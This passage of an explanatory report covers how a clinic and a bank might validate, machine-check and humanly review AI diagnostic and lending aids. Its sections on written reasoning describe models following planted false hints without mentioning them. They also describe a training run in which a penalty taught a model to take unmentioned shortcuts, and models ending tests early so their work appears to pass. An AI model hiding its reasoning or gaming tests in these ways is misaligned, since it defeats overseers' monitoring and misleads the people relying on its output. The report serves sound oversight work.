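To show that the aid misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 heart attacks, the clinic would need about 3,000 patients who had one. If it sees 1,000 patients with these complaints a year and 20 of them have heart attacks, collecting that many cases would take 150 years. Collecting even 300 would take 15 years, and three months of silent running would include only about five. One clinic therefore cannot establish a low miss rate alone, and has to pool past cases with other clinics or get them from the vendor.

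Three conditions can make the true bound worse than $3/n$ suggests.

- **Repeated cases.** Running one case ten times does not give ten independent cases. The Mount Sinai-led study produced more than 10 million outputs, but from 601 cases, of which 501 were variations on 50 templates.
- **Missed failures.** If markers notice only a share $d$ of failures, the bound becomes $3/(dn)$. With markers who catch half, 3,000 apparently clean cases show only that the rate is below about 1 in 500. Planted errors give an estimate of $d$.
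- **Excluded cases.** Among the 4,693 Penda patients whose clinicians had the tool, reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to it. The bound is about 1 in 1,600, but it does not apply to the emergency patients whom the trial excluded.

Requiring zero failures can also mean rejecting a good system. An aid with a true failure rate of 1 in 500 emergencies has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 300 cases. The clinic can allow for a failure or two by testing more cases. At most one failure in about 475 cases, or at most two in about 630, supports the same 1% bound, and this aid would pass the larger test about 87% of the time. The clinic has to choose the number of cases beforehand, because the bound no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good.

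### A standard for each invented system

The standard should depend on how much harm an error could do and how easily someone could correct it. A missed heart attack may be fatal within hours, whereas a weak loan draft usually costs money, and an officer has days to find the fault. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Diagnostic aid | Loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious failure | Proposes discharge for a patient with a dangerous condition | Omits a fact that would have changed the decision |
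| Past cases with something to miss | 630 confirmed emergencies from several clinics, with at most two failures | 300 files that contain such a fact, with no failures |
| Ordinary past cases | 300 visits, with a limit on needless transfers | 300 files, with a limit on false warnings |
| Expert scoring | Three physicians score 200 plans for harm and omissions | Two officers score 200 drafts and trace each figure to its source |
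| Silent running | Three months, with same-day review of possible emergencies | Three months beside the officers' own assessments |
| Later outcomes | Contact with patients after 30 days | Missed payments at six and 12 months, then defaults, weighted for declined applications |
| Randomized trial | Required across a network of clinics before wide use for chest pain | Useful but not required |

The ordinary cases test whether the aid refers people unnecessarily, since an aid that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. For both systems, the evaluator should run each case five times and count the case as failed if any run fails. SR 26-2, the US guidance on models, calls the bank's last measure outcomes analysis.

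The aid's results support a bound of 1%, which would be far too high if the aid worked alone. That bound is defensible only while a clinician assesses every patient with chest pain, whatever the aid advises. Before anyone relaxes that rule, the vendor should show results on at least 3,000 emergencies, which a company that sells to many clinics can collect.

The bank can start without a trial because it can check drafts against the documents and correct any errors before lending. A trial would still be cheap. The bank could randomly choose which applications get an AI draft, then compare the two groups on time taken, errors found later and early missed payments.

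### Whether to require a trial when models keep changing

The best argument for requiring a trial is that good results in earlier tests have not reliably predicted results in use. Penda's tool was associated with fewer errors, but the trial found no clear improvement in patients' outcomes. In the NOHARM experiment, physicians left out good advice that was on the screen. Benchmarking the model alone would not have revealed either result.

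One argument against requiring a full trial of every model version is that trials take time. The Penda trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues say that performance depends on the model version and that newer versions are likely to do better. Requiring a full trial of each one could therefore keep clinics on an old model or leave them with none. The delay may also harm patients whose clinicians lack specialist advice. A trial of ordinary size would still not establish how well a model handles rare emergencies.

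Independent testing of other kinds can be much faster. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in January 2026, and *Nature Medicine* published a safety evaluation of it the following month. The evaluation found that the product may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

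When a vendor replaces the model but keeps the same interface, how clinicians respond to a warning, or whether they have time to read it, probably changes little, but the model's errors may change completely. So it makes sense to use a trial to study how clinicians work with the system, and a fixed set of cases to test each version's errors.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues in which developers update a model during a trial, under the trial's supervision. For example, a network of 20 clinics could introduce the aid in random order over a year. Each new version would first have to pass the past-case tests and a short silent run. The trial would then measure the benefit of the service as patients receive it, including the updates. Staff would have to record which version advised on each case, because the average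 results could otherwise hide a bad version.

The past cases have to stay private, because a model that has trained on them will pass without being any safer. Wu and colleagues showed this by deliberately exposing two models to the public part of NOHARM. Both then scored almost perfectly on that part but not on the cases kept private. The clinics should also replace some cases each year, since a vendor that sees its results after every update can gradually fit the product to the test.

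A trial of the service is therefore a reasonable condition for using the diagnostic aid widely for patients with chest pain. Not every new version needs another trial, but one would be justified if an update changed the aid's role, for example by letting nurses act on its advice before a physician arrives.

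## Checking answers and written reasoning by machine

Validation measures how often a system is wrong across many cases. Once staff are using the system, the clinic and the bank also need to catch individual wrong answers before anyone acts on them. Software can check every output within seconds. The checks below are ordered from most to least reliable, and the most reliable ones cover the fewest kinds of error.

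| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A miscalculated debt ratio, or a discharge proposed while a troponin result is pending | Anything nobody wrote a rule for, and errors in the data it reads |
| Matching claims to the file | An invented ECG finding, or a figure that differs from the accounts | Omitted facts, and bad conclusions from true facts |
| Trained verifier | A false medical claim or a faulty step in the reasoning | Facts that neither its training nor its library covers |
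| Second general model as judge | Many kinds of error, including ones nobody listed | Errors that it would make itself |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a short program that always gives the same result for the same input. One useful rule for the loan assistant recalculates the coverage ratio, a firm's yearly cash from operations divided by its yearly loan payments. Suppose a bakery earns $90,000 in cash and pays $60,000 on existing loans, and the new loan would add $15,000. The draft reports a ratio of 1.5 because the model left out the new loan. The program calculates

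$$\frac{90{,}000}{60{,}000 + 15{,}000} = 1.2,$$

and blocks the draft if the bank's policy requires at least 1.25. For the diagnostic aid, a rule can compare a proposed dose with the maximum for the patient's age and kidney function. Another can block a scan that needs contrast dye if the record lists an allergy to it.

Such rules depend on the data they read. Augmentin contains a penicillin, but if a nurse typed "hives after Augmentin" in a note, a program that reads only the coded allergy list will miss it. The coverage ratio will also be wrong if the bakery's owner has borrowed from a relative and left the debt out of the accounts. Rules go out of date too, so someone has to update the dose limit when the guideline changes. The great advantage of rules is that anyone can read the list and see what it leaves out.

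A computer can also check the logic of some reasoning. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models translate a problem's facts and rules into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The models then tried to prove a statement, tried to prove its opposite, and argued that the evidence proves neither. Lean checked the two attempted proofs. The bank could use this method to check whether a covenant forbids a new loan.

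Lean confirms only that a conclusion follows from the premises, so a mistranslated covenant can produce a valid proof of the wrong answer. Arguments that the evidence is insufficient get no formal check, though the aid should often reach that conclusion. The researchers tested the method on logic puzzles, not on medical or financial cases.

### Matching claims to the file

A claim-to-source check flags any statement in the output that no passage in the file supports, as the Mount Sinai team's detector did for hospital summaries. An ordinary program can check figures and word-for-word quotations almost perfectly. Checking a paraphrase requires a language model to decide whether the passage supports it, and the model can make mistakes.

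Checkers should be tested on negations and exceptions in particular. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), earlier research found that language models often answer inconsistently when someone rephrases or negates a statement. Suppose a tax letter lists nothing as overdue "except payroll tax under appeal". The bank can test the checker by giving it this letter twice, first with the claim "the firm has overdue taxes" and then with the claim "the firm has no overdue taxes". If the checker accepts both claims, it is not handling the letter reliably.

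A draft can mislead even when every statement in it matches its source. It might correctly report that sales rose 20% but leave out that one customer, who has since left, accounted for the whole increase. A bank can catch some of these omissions by also checking each draft against a list of essential facts, such as the largest customer's share of sales, but a standard list will not include an unusual fact that matters only for one firm.

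### Med-TIV, a verifier that looks things up

The first two checks cannot judge medical reasoning, such as whether a patient's symptoms fit a particular drug. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to do this. Their verifier, Med-TIV, works as follows:

1. It reads a medical question and another model's written reasoning, and analyzes the reasoning step by step.
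2. If it lacks a fact, it writes a search query. A search engine returns the three most relevant passages from about 24 million, taken from research abstracts and medical textbooks.
3. It reads the passages and continues its analysis, searching again if necessary.
4. It gives a verdict of 1 if it finds no errors in the reasoning and 0 if it finds any.

In one example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after chemotherapy. The question asks how the drug responsible acts against the cancer. The model being checked attributed the symptoms to a group of drugs called taxanes and chose their mechanism. The verifier, Med-TIV, noted that this cancer is often treated with cisplatin, searched for the drug's side effects, and confirmed that they include hearing damage. It rejected the model's reasoning because cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA.

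The search helped, but the verifier recalled the key fact, that cisplatin is a usual treatment, before it searched. Without that fact it might have searched for taxanes instead and accepted the wrong answer.

#### How the team trained it

The team trained the verifier on medical questions with sample reasoning already labeled correct or incorrect. Each of two rounds used 20,000 samples, half of them incorrect. The verifier judged each sample several times, and the team kept only samples for which the attempts earned different rewards, since the verifier could not learn from the others. The team used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

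The verifier received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and its output was in the right format, and 0 if its verdict was wrong. As with any outcome reward, the reward did not depend on whether the verifier searched sensibly or gave a sound explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may lead to poor or redundant searches.

#### What it achieved

To test Med-TIV on MedQA, the team had other models answer each examination question up to 32 times. The verifier discarded attempts it judged faulty, and the most common answer among the rest became the final answer. Suppose 18 attempts choose B and 14 choose D. If the verifier rejects 12 of the B attempts and three of the D attempts, D wins by 11 to 6.

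| Model answering | One attempt | Plain vote | Vote after Med-TIV's screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed-7B, medical | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

Med-TIV improved on a plain vote by almost nine percentage points for the weakest model but by less than one for the largest. All three models finished at about the same level, which suggests that the verifier's knowledge limited their performance. The verifier has only about 8 billion parameters. A hospital's product would probably use a much stronger model, and a verifier of this size might add little to it.

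Search contributed less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning without search raised Qwen2.5-7B from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it only to 70.5%. The team also points out that the library may lack recent findings, rare diseases and local guidelines.

These figures measure the accuracy of the winning answers. A clinic that wants to screen individual recommendations needs to know how often the verifier accepts a faulty one and how often it rejects a sound one. The rate of rejecting sound ones is especially important because faulty answers are much rarer in use than in the training data. Suppose the verifier catches 90% of faulty recommendations and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are faulty, it flags 45 faulty ones and 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false.

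### A second general model as judge

The easiest check to set up is to ask another language model whether a recommendation is sound. The model needs no special training and can comment on anything, but nobody can list in advance which errors it will miss.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined simple judges that marked an answer correct if it matched their own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because both sometimes chose the same wrong answer. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. If the clinic's judge is weaker than its aid, it may reject some of the aid's best advice. Kim and colleagues recommend using cases with known answers to adjust the results for each pairing of model and judge.

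The judge should also work through the case before it sees the aid's recommendation, because language models are easily swayed by a suggested answer, as the experiments on planted hints below show.

### Why checkers share blind spots

Adding a second check helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of errors get past both, which is 10 in every 1,000. But if the second check misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, 6% get past both, which is 60 in every 1,000.

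| | Independent misses | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks catch the error | 810 | 860 |
| Only one catches it | 180 | 80 |
| Neither catches it | 10 | 60 |

With shared blind spots, the checks disagree on fewer errors, so they look more dependable while letting through six times as many.

The 60% here is an illustration, but Kim and colleagues found similar overlap in a related measure. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models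 make more similar mistakes.

Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automated judge, language models and decision models, at marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. Possible causes include literal reading of the criteria and similar training, but the data could not separate them.

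To measure this overlap, the clinic should plant known errors. If it plants 300 and the first check misses 30, it can count how many of those 30 the second check catches. It cannot measure the overlap by counting how often its checkers agree. Methods that estimate error rates from agreement usually assume independent errors, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* notes that these methods break down when models share errors.

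It is better to combine checks that work in different ways. For example, a program that recalculates a coverage ratio will not repeat a language model's error in interpreting the accounts. But checks that use the same file will all miss an error in it.

### Whether written reasoning shows the basis of an answer

Med-TIV evaluates reasoning written by another model, and a clinician may read the same text to decide whether to trust a recommendation. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Written reasoning may be unfaithful because the model's internal calculations produce both the text and the answer, and the text need not describe those calculations. Training that rewards only the answer does not reward describing them accurately.

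To test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, researchers usually change the input and see what happens to both the answer and the explanation. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 MedQA questions to test three commercial models current in 2025 this way.

In the first experiment, the models gave up to five reasons for each answer and quoted the part of the question that supported each reason. The researchers blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which suggests that many of the stated reasons were not necessary for the answer.

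That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because examination questions often contain several clues to the same answer. If either of two findings is enough for a diagnosis, deleting one does not change the answer, even if the model used both. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting single steps cannot detect such combinations.

The second kind of evidence is more troubling. The researchers added a false hint to each question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

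| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The explanations usually gave a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign of the hint that prompted it. Mentioning the hint did not make a model less likely to follow it, since Claude followed it about as often as the other models did. The hints were unusually blunt, and a model might reasonably treat them as instructions. The researchers identified mentions by searching for certain phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones.

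Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported an earlier test of this kind on general questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an earlier answer by the same model, and an answer key hidden in the question's data. All six point to the same wrong answer.

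Hints also occur naturally in medical records and loan files. A referral letter may mention "probable reflux", and an email from the branch manager may describe the applicant as "a strong client". The clinic can take 50 cases with known diagnoses, add a wrong suggestion to the referral letter in a copy of each, and count how often the aid changes its recommendation and how often its explanation cites the letter. The bank can run the same test with the manager's email.

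#### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can reflect how a model reached its answer even if it omits a hint that influenced that answer. In one of its examples, a model is asked whether a coin could be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model writes that the coin would sink or get stuck, and answers no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it writes that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along, and answers yes. The second argument never mentions the professor, but the model may still have reached its new answer through that argument.

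This is a fair objection to treating every unmentioned hint as proof that the model's written reasoning is irrelevant. It is less reassuring to a clinician, who needs to know that the reasoning would have reached the opposite conclusion without the referral letter.

*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to find where a hint takes effect. The researcher restarts the model many times from each of several points in its reasoning and records how often it reaches each answer. A sudden shift in the answers after one sentence suggests that the hint changed a particular step. A gradual shift suggests a slight bias that builds up without any obviously bad step, so a checker looking for errors would probably miss it. Buyers can use this method only if the vendor lets them see the reasoning and restart the model partway through it.

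### When training penalizes what the model writes

Developers may be tempted to penalize signs of bad behavior in a model's written reasoning to make it look better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

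According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of any released model.

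Cleaner written reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model behaves better. The clinic and the bank should ask whether training rewarded or penalized the model based on its written reasoning, as some process rewards do.

This also complicates the case for training a loan assistant with a reward that checks its reasons against documents. Such a reward reduced invented claims in the stock-picking experiment, and Google's result came from a different kind of pressure. But the reward may also teach the model to write whatever satisfies the checker, so the bank should check finished drafts with a different method from the one the vendor used in training.

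### Reasons for refusing credit

When a US bank turns down a loan, the law requires its stated reasons to be faithful. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to receive them. Under the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender must disclose the principal reasons, with no set number, and they must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. A well-written paragraph about the applicant's weaknesses does not meet that standard if something else led to the refusal.

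America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* says a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failed credit score as the reason for adverse action. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The rule also covers business credit, for which the CFPB publishes sample notices. Firms with more than $1 million in yearly revenue generally receive written reasons only if they ask.

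In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons for credit decisions. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains in force because withdrawing guidance does not change the regulation. The commentary still contained the duty in August 2026.

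The CFPB has since cut back other parts of Regulation B. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organizations sued on October 29 over changes to three protections. The agency's November 2025 proposal covered unintentional discrimination, discouraging people from applying, and special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, but not refusal notices.

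States may require more. A Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers from January 1, 2027, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks will also have to show customers the data that AI used to refuse a loan and let them correct mistakes. A bank can meet the data requirement by recording what the assistant read, which is much easier than finding out which facts affected the decision.

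#### Testing whether the stated reasons mattered

At the invented bank, a credit officer makes the decision, so the notice must give the officer's reasons. That is straightforward if the officer weighed the facts, but if the officer only accepted the assistant's rating, the real reasons are whatever produced the rating, and the bank may not know them.

The bank can test the stated reasons by changing the facts behind them. Suppose the assistant rates a bakery as high risk and cites a thin cash reserve and dependence on one customer. A reviewer makes copies of the file, changes these facts wherever they appear, and runs the assistant ten times on each copy. The results below are invented.

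| Version of the file | Runs that rate the bakery high risk |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 |
| Ample cash | 9 |
| Many customers | 8 |
| Ample cash and many customers | 1 |

Neither change has much effect alone, but together they nearly eliminate the high rating, so the stated reasons seem to be the real ones. If the last row had shown nine runs, something else would have caused the high rating, perhaps the bakery's neighborhood.

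The test is too slow to run on every refusal, but the bank can run it on a sample. In a safer design, the officer sets the rating using a written policy or a conventional credit score whose factors the bank can list, and the assistant only summarizes the evidence. Even accurate reasons can raise a legal problem. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

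### Why the reasoning is still worth checking

Written reasoning is still useful, because it can be checked for false statements whether or not they influenced the answer. In the mercury example, the model writes in its first argument that mercury has very low viscosity and, one sentence later, that it has high viscosity. A checker can spot that contradiction without knowing how the model reached its answer. The answer was also wrong, because an ordinary coin floats on mercury.

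OpenAI research from 2025, described by Naru News, provides direct evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps catch misbehavior. A monitor looked for cases where a model ended tests early so that its work would appear to pass. It caught 60% of these cases from the model's actions alone and 95% when it also read the reasoning. The benefit depends on training that does not target the reasoning, as Google's later result shows, and a medical error that the model does not recognize may not be evident in its reasoning.

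If a check finds an error in the aid's reasoning, such as a pending troponin result described as normal, the software should hold back the recommendation until a clinician has looked at the case. If the check finds nothing wrong, the recommendation should still go through every other check, and the clinician should judge it on the findings in the record, as FDA's criterion on independent review calls for.

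## Deciding which people check the output

Machine checks miss some errors, and both invented systems leave the decision to a person. Their safety therefore depends partly on whether that person notices wrong advice. Experiments suggest that reviewers catch some kinds of error well but often miss others, so the clinic and the bank have to decide who reviews which cases, and then measure how well the review works.

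### Who could check

| Checker | What they can see | Time available | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician or credit officer | The patient or business owner in person, and the file | Minutes for a patient, perhaps an hour for a loan | This decision |
| Second specialist | The file, and perhaps the first person's decision | Longer, but only for selected cases | This decision, if the rules require both to agree |
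| Independent validation team | Many cases and their outcomes | Weeks, usually after the decisions | Limits on use, or withdrawal of the system |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the organization and vendor share | A few weeks a year | Usually nothing directly |

Only the treating clinician can see that a patient is pale and sweating, and the credit officer may be the only checker who has visited the borrower's bakery. But neither can see a pattern across 500 cases, such as AI drafts that regularly understate the risk of firms with one large customer. The validation team can find that pattern, though too late to help the first few borrowers.

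A checker may also lack seemingly basic information. Nolla Health, a company whose AI prescribes acne treatments in Utah, must share data with state-vetted outside auditors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires data about individual patients to be de-identified before it goes to anyone for external validation. An auditor could therefore check whether a prescription fitted the patient's recorded answers, but could not call the patient to ask whether those answers were right.

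### Whether people notice wrong advice

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and question AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

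| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages include three cases where both groups received the same advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points on the other three. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so physicians who read the wrong advice probably lost more than 28 points.

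No group in the trial worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Physicians given flawed advice were misled, but they also missed the correct advice that the other group received, which may account for some of the 28 points. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make people reliable reviewers.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department that looked at errors that a model made by itself. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model, with a doctor reviewing each draft. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

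| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

A doctor who has just examined a child will probably notice an invented symptom. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it reads naturally and refers to something in the notes. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. The bank could have the same problem if its assistant expanded "PG" to "parent guarantee" when the officer meant a personal guarantee from the owner.

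Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a manager who looked only at how often they edited would have thought them attentive. To find what reviewers miss, someone has to compare the original draft, the final version and the record. None of the final documents contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential, but a sample of 58 can rule out only a rate above about 5%.

The closest evidence for lending comes from online workers rather than credit officers. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had these workers estimate the risk that borrowers would default, with and without an algorithm's estimate. Some ways of presenting the estimate made the workers more accurate. But in every version, they were poor at judging their own accuracy and the algorithm's, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed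 better. Experienced officers may do better, but a well-written draft is also more persuasive than a bare number, so the bank should test its own staff.

### What imperfect review does to 1,000 recommendations

Suppose 30 of 1,000 recommendations are harmful. A reviewer who catches 60% of them and wrongly overturns 2% of the 970 sound ones stops 18 harmful recommendations, lets 12 through and overturns about 19 sound ones.

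A catch rate of 60% is realistic and perhaps generous. Doctors in the discharge trial corrected 24 of the 44 errors in the table, or 55%. Clinicians in the Kenyan safety study fully rejected harmful advice in only 41% of the encounters where it appeared.

Whether the review is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $h$ be the share of recommendations that are harmful, $d$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, and $f$ the share of sound ones that the reviewer overturns. If a harmful recommendation costs $H$ and a lost sound one costs $G$, then, leaving aside the reviewer's time, review helps when

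$$h\,d\,H > (1-h)\,f\,G.$$

With the numbers above, review is worthwhile if a harmful recommendation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as losing a sound one. If a better model cut the harmful recommendations from 30 to three, the reviewer would stop about two of them and still lose about 20 sound ones, so a harmful recommendation would have to be 11 times as bad. Reviewing everything in the same way therefore becomes harder to justify as a model improves.

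$G$ can be large. If the aid correctly recommends a hospital transfer and the clinician sends the patient home, overriding the aid could be the most serious mistake of the year. The clinic should calculate the two sides separately for transfers and discharges.

A second person can help in different ways. In the third row of the table below, the second reviewer has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently. In the last row, a specialist sees only the 37 recommendations that the first reviewer overturned, restores 80% of the sound ones, and mistakenly restores 10% of the harmful ones.

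| Arrangement | Harmful recommendations that get through | Sound ones lost |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 30 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 12 | 19 |
| Two reviewers, either of whom can overturn | 5 | 38 |
| One reviewer, and a specialist who rechecks overturned cases | 14 | 4 |

The clinic would want two reviewers to check any proposal to discharge a patient with chest pain, because a miss can be fatal. For ordinary loans, the last arrangement makes better use of the specialist's time, since the specialist reads 37 files instead of 1,000.

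The figure of five assumes that the two reviewers judge independently. If the second reviewer can see the first one's approval, and so catches only a quarter of the remaining errors, nine harmful recommendations get through. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's decision.

### When a person and a model do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, a person and a model together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to fall short in tasks that involved making a decision and to do better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

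In one experiment in their review, people identified birds from photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, which involved detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Adding people to the AI probably helped only with the birds because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are little better than chance at spotting a fake review have no good way of deciding when to overrule the AI.

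Preparing a discharge note involves both deciding and writing. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, summarizes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote 300 notes themselves and edited 300 drafts from a language model, all based on 50 cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, the edited notes scored higher than the physicians' own notes for correctness (4.38 against 4.20), clinical usefulness (4.17 against 3.85) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03). The model's unedited drafts scored higher still for completeness (4.34), so the physicians had evidently removed some useful material. That drop in completeness is small, but it matches what physicians did with the AI's advice in the NOHARM experiment.

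Reviewers are more useful when they have information that the AI lacks. Many AI systems scored higher than physicians on NOHARM's written cases, so a physician who rereads the same text may not improve on the aid's advice, but pressing on the patient's abdomen gives the physician information that the aid lacks. The clinic should direct its clinicians towards findings from physical examination, and the bank should ask its officers about the owner, the premises and local trade.

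### Ways to organize a review

#### Judging before seeing the advice

The clinician can record a provisional next step before the aid displays its own. This shows what the clinician thought without help, and if that step differs from the aid's, the case deserves a second look. At the bank, the officer could enter a provisional risk grade and two reasons before opening the draft. Those notes would also help the bank give the officer's real reasons if it refused the loan and had to explain why.

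The method takes time, and a busy clinician who has to enter something may type "observe" for every patient just to see the aid's answer. People can also become attached to their first opinion and dismiss good advice. The clinic could require the step only for chest pain, and check whether the provisional entries vary with the patients' conditions.

#### Showing evidence and warnings

The aid could display the relevant findings, their sources and any missing tests, without a diagnosis. This makes it harder for the clinician to accept a conclusion without thinking, and fits the FDA's criterion on independent review. But it withholds the most useful part of the advice when the patient has a disease the clinician would not have thought of. One compromise is to show the evidence first and the diagnosis after the clinician has responded.

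Another option is to show the advice with a warning about its reliability. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians who had AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of those given by three language models from different families.

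The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That is encouraging for such a cheap measure, though the trial tested the two cues together and cannot show which one helped. The researchers also chose and inserted the errors themselves. Other models may spot such errors more easily than mistakes that models share, and the light could be green for those shared mistakes.

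#### Planting known errors

Planted errors can also measure how vigilant staff are in daily use. At the bank, software could change one figure in an occasional draft and block the loan decision until someone corrects the figure. The clinic can use simulated patients or closed cases, since it should not show false advice about a real patient. However, staff may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

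Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points. If they catch six of ten, the true rate could be roughly 26% to 88%. The errors should also be of several kinds, with results reported separately for each, because doctors in the discharge trial were three times as good at removing unsupported statements as at correcting abbreviations. A manager who planted only invented symptoms would have concluded that the doctors were catching four in five errors overall.

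Staff should know that the program exists and is meant to test the review process. If the bank used the results to discipline individuals, officers might start querying sound drafts to protect themselves, which would mean more good recommendations are lost.

#### Reviewing a sample

Checking a sample takes less time but finds few rare errors. Suppose 12 harmful recommendations remain among 1,000 after the first review. A random sample of 50 has about a 54% chance of containing none of them. If nine of the 12 are among 200 high-risk cases, a random sample of 50 from that group has only a 7% chance of missing all nine. The validation team should take most of its sample from high-risk cases but also include some random cases, because it may be wrong about which cases are high-risk.

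A sample review usually comes after the decision. The clinic can use it to learn how often patients receive bad advice, but the review does not protect the patient who has already gone home. The bank can draw its sample before it pays out the loans and correct the errors it finds.

### Loss of skill among reviewers

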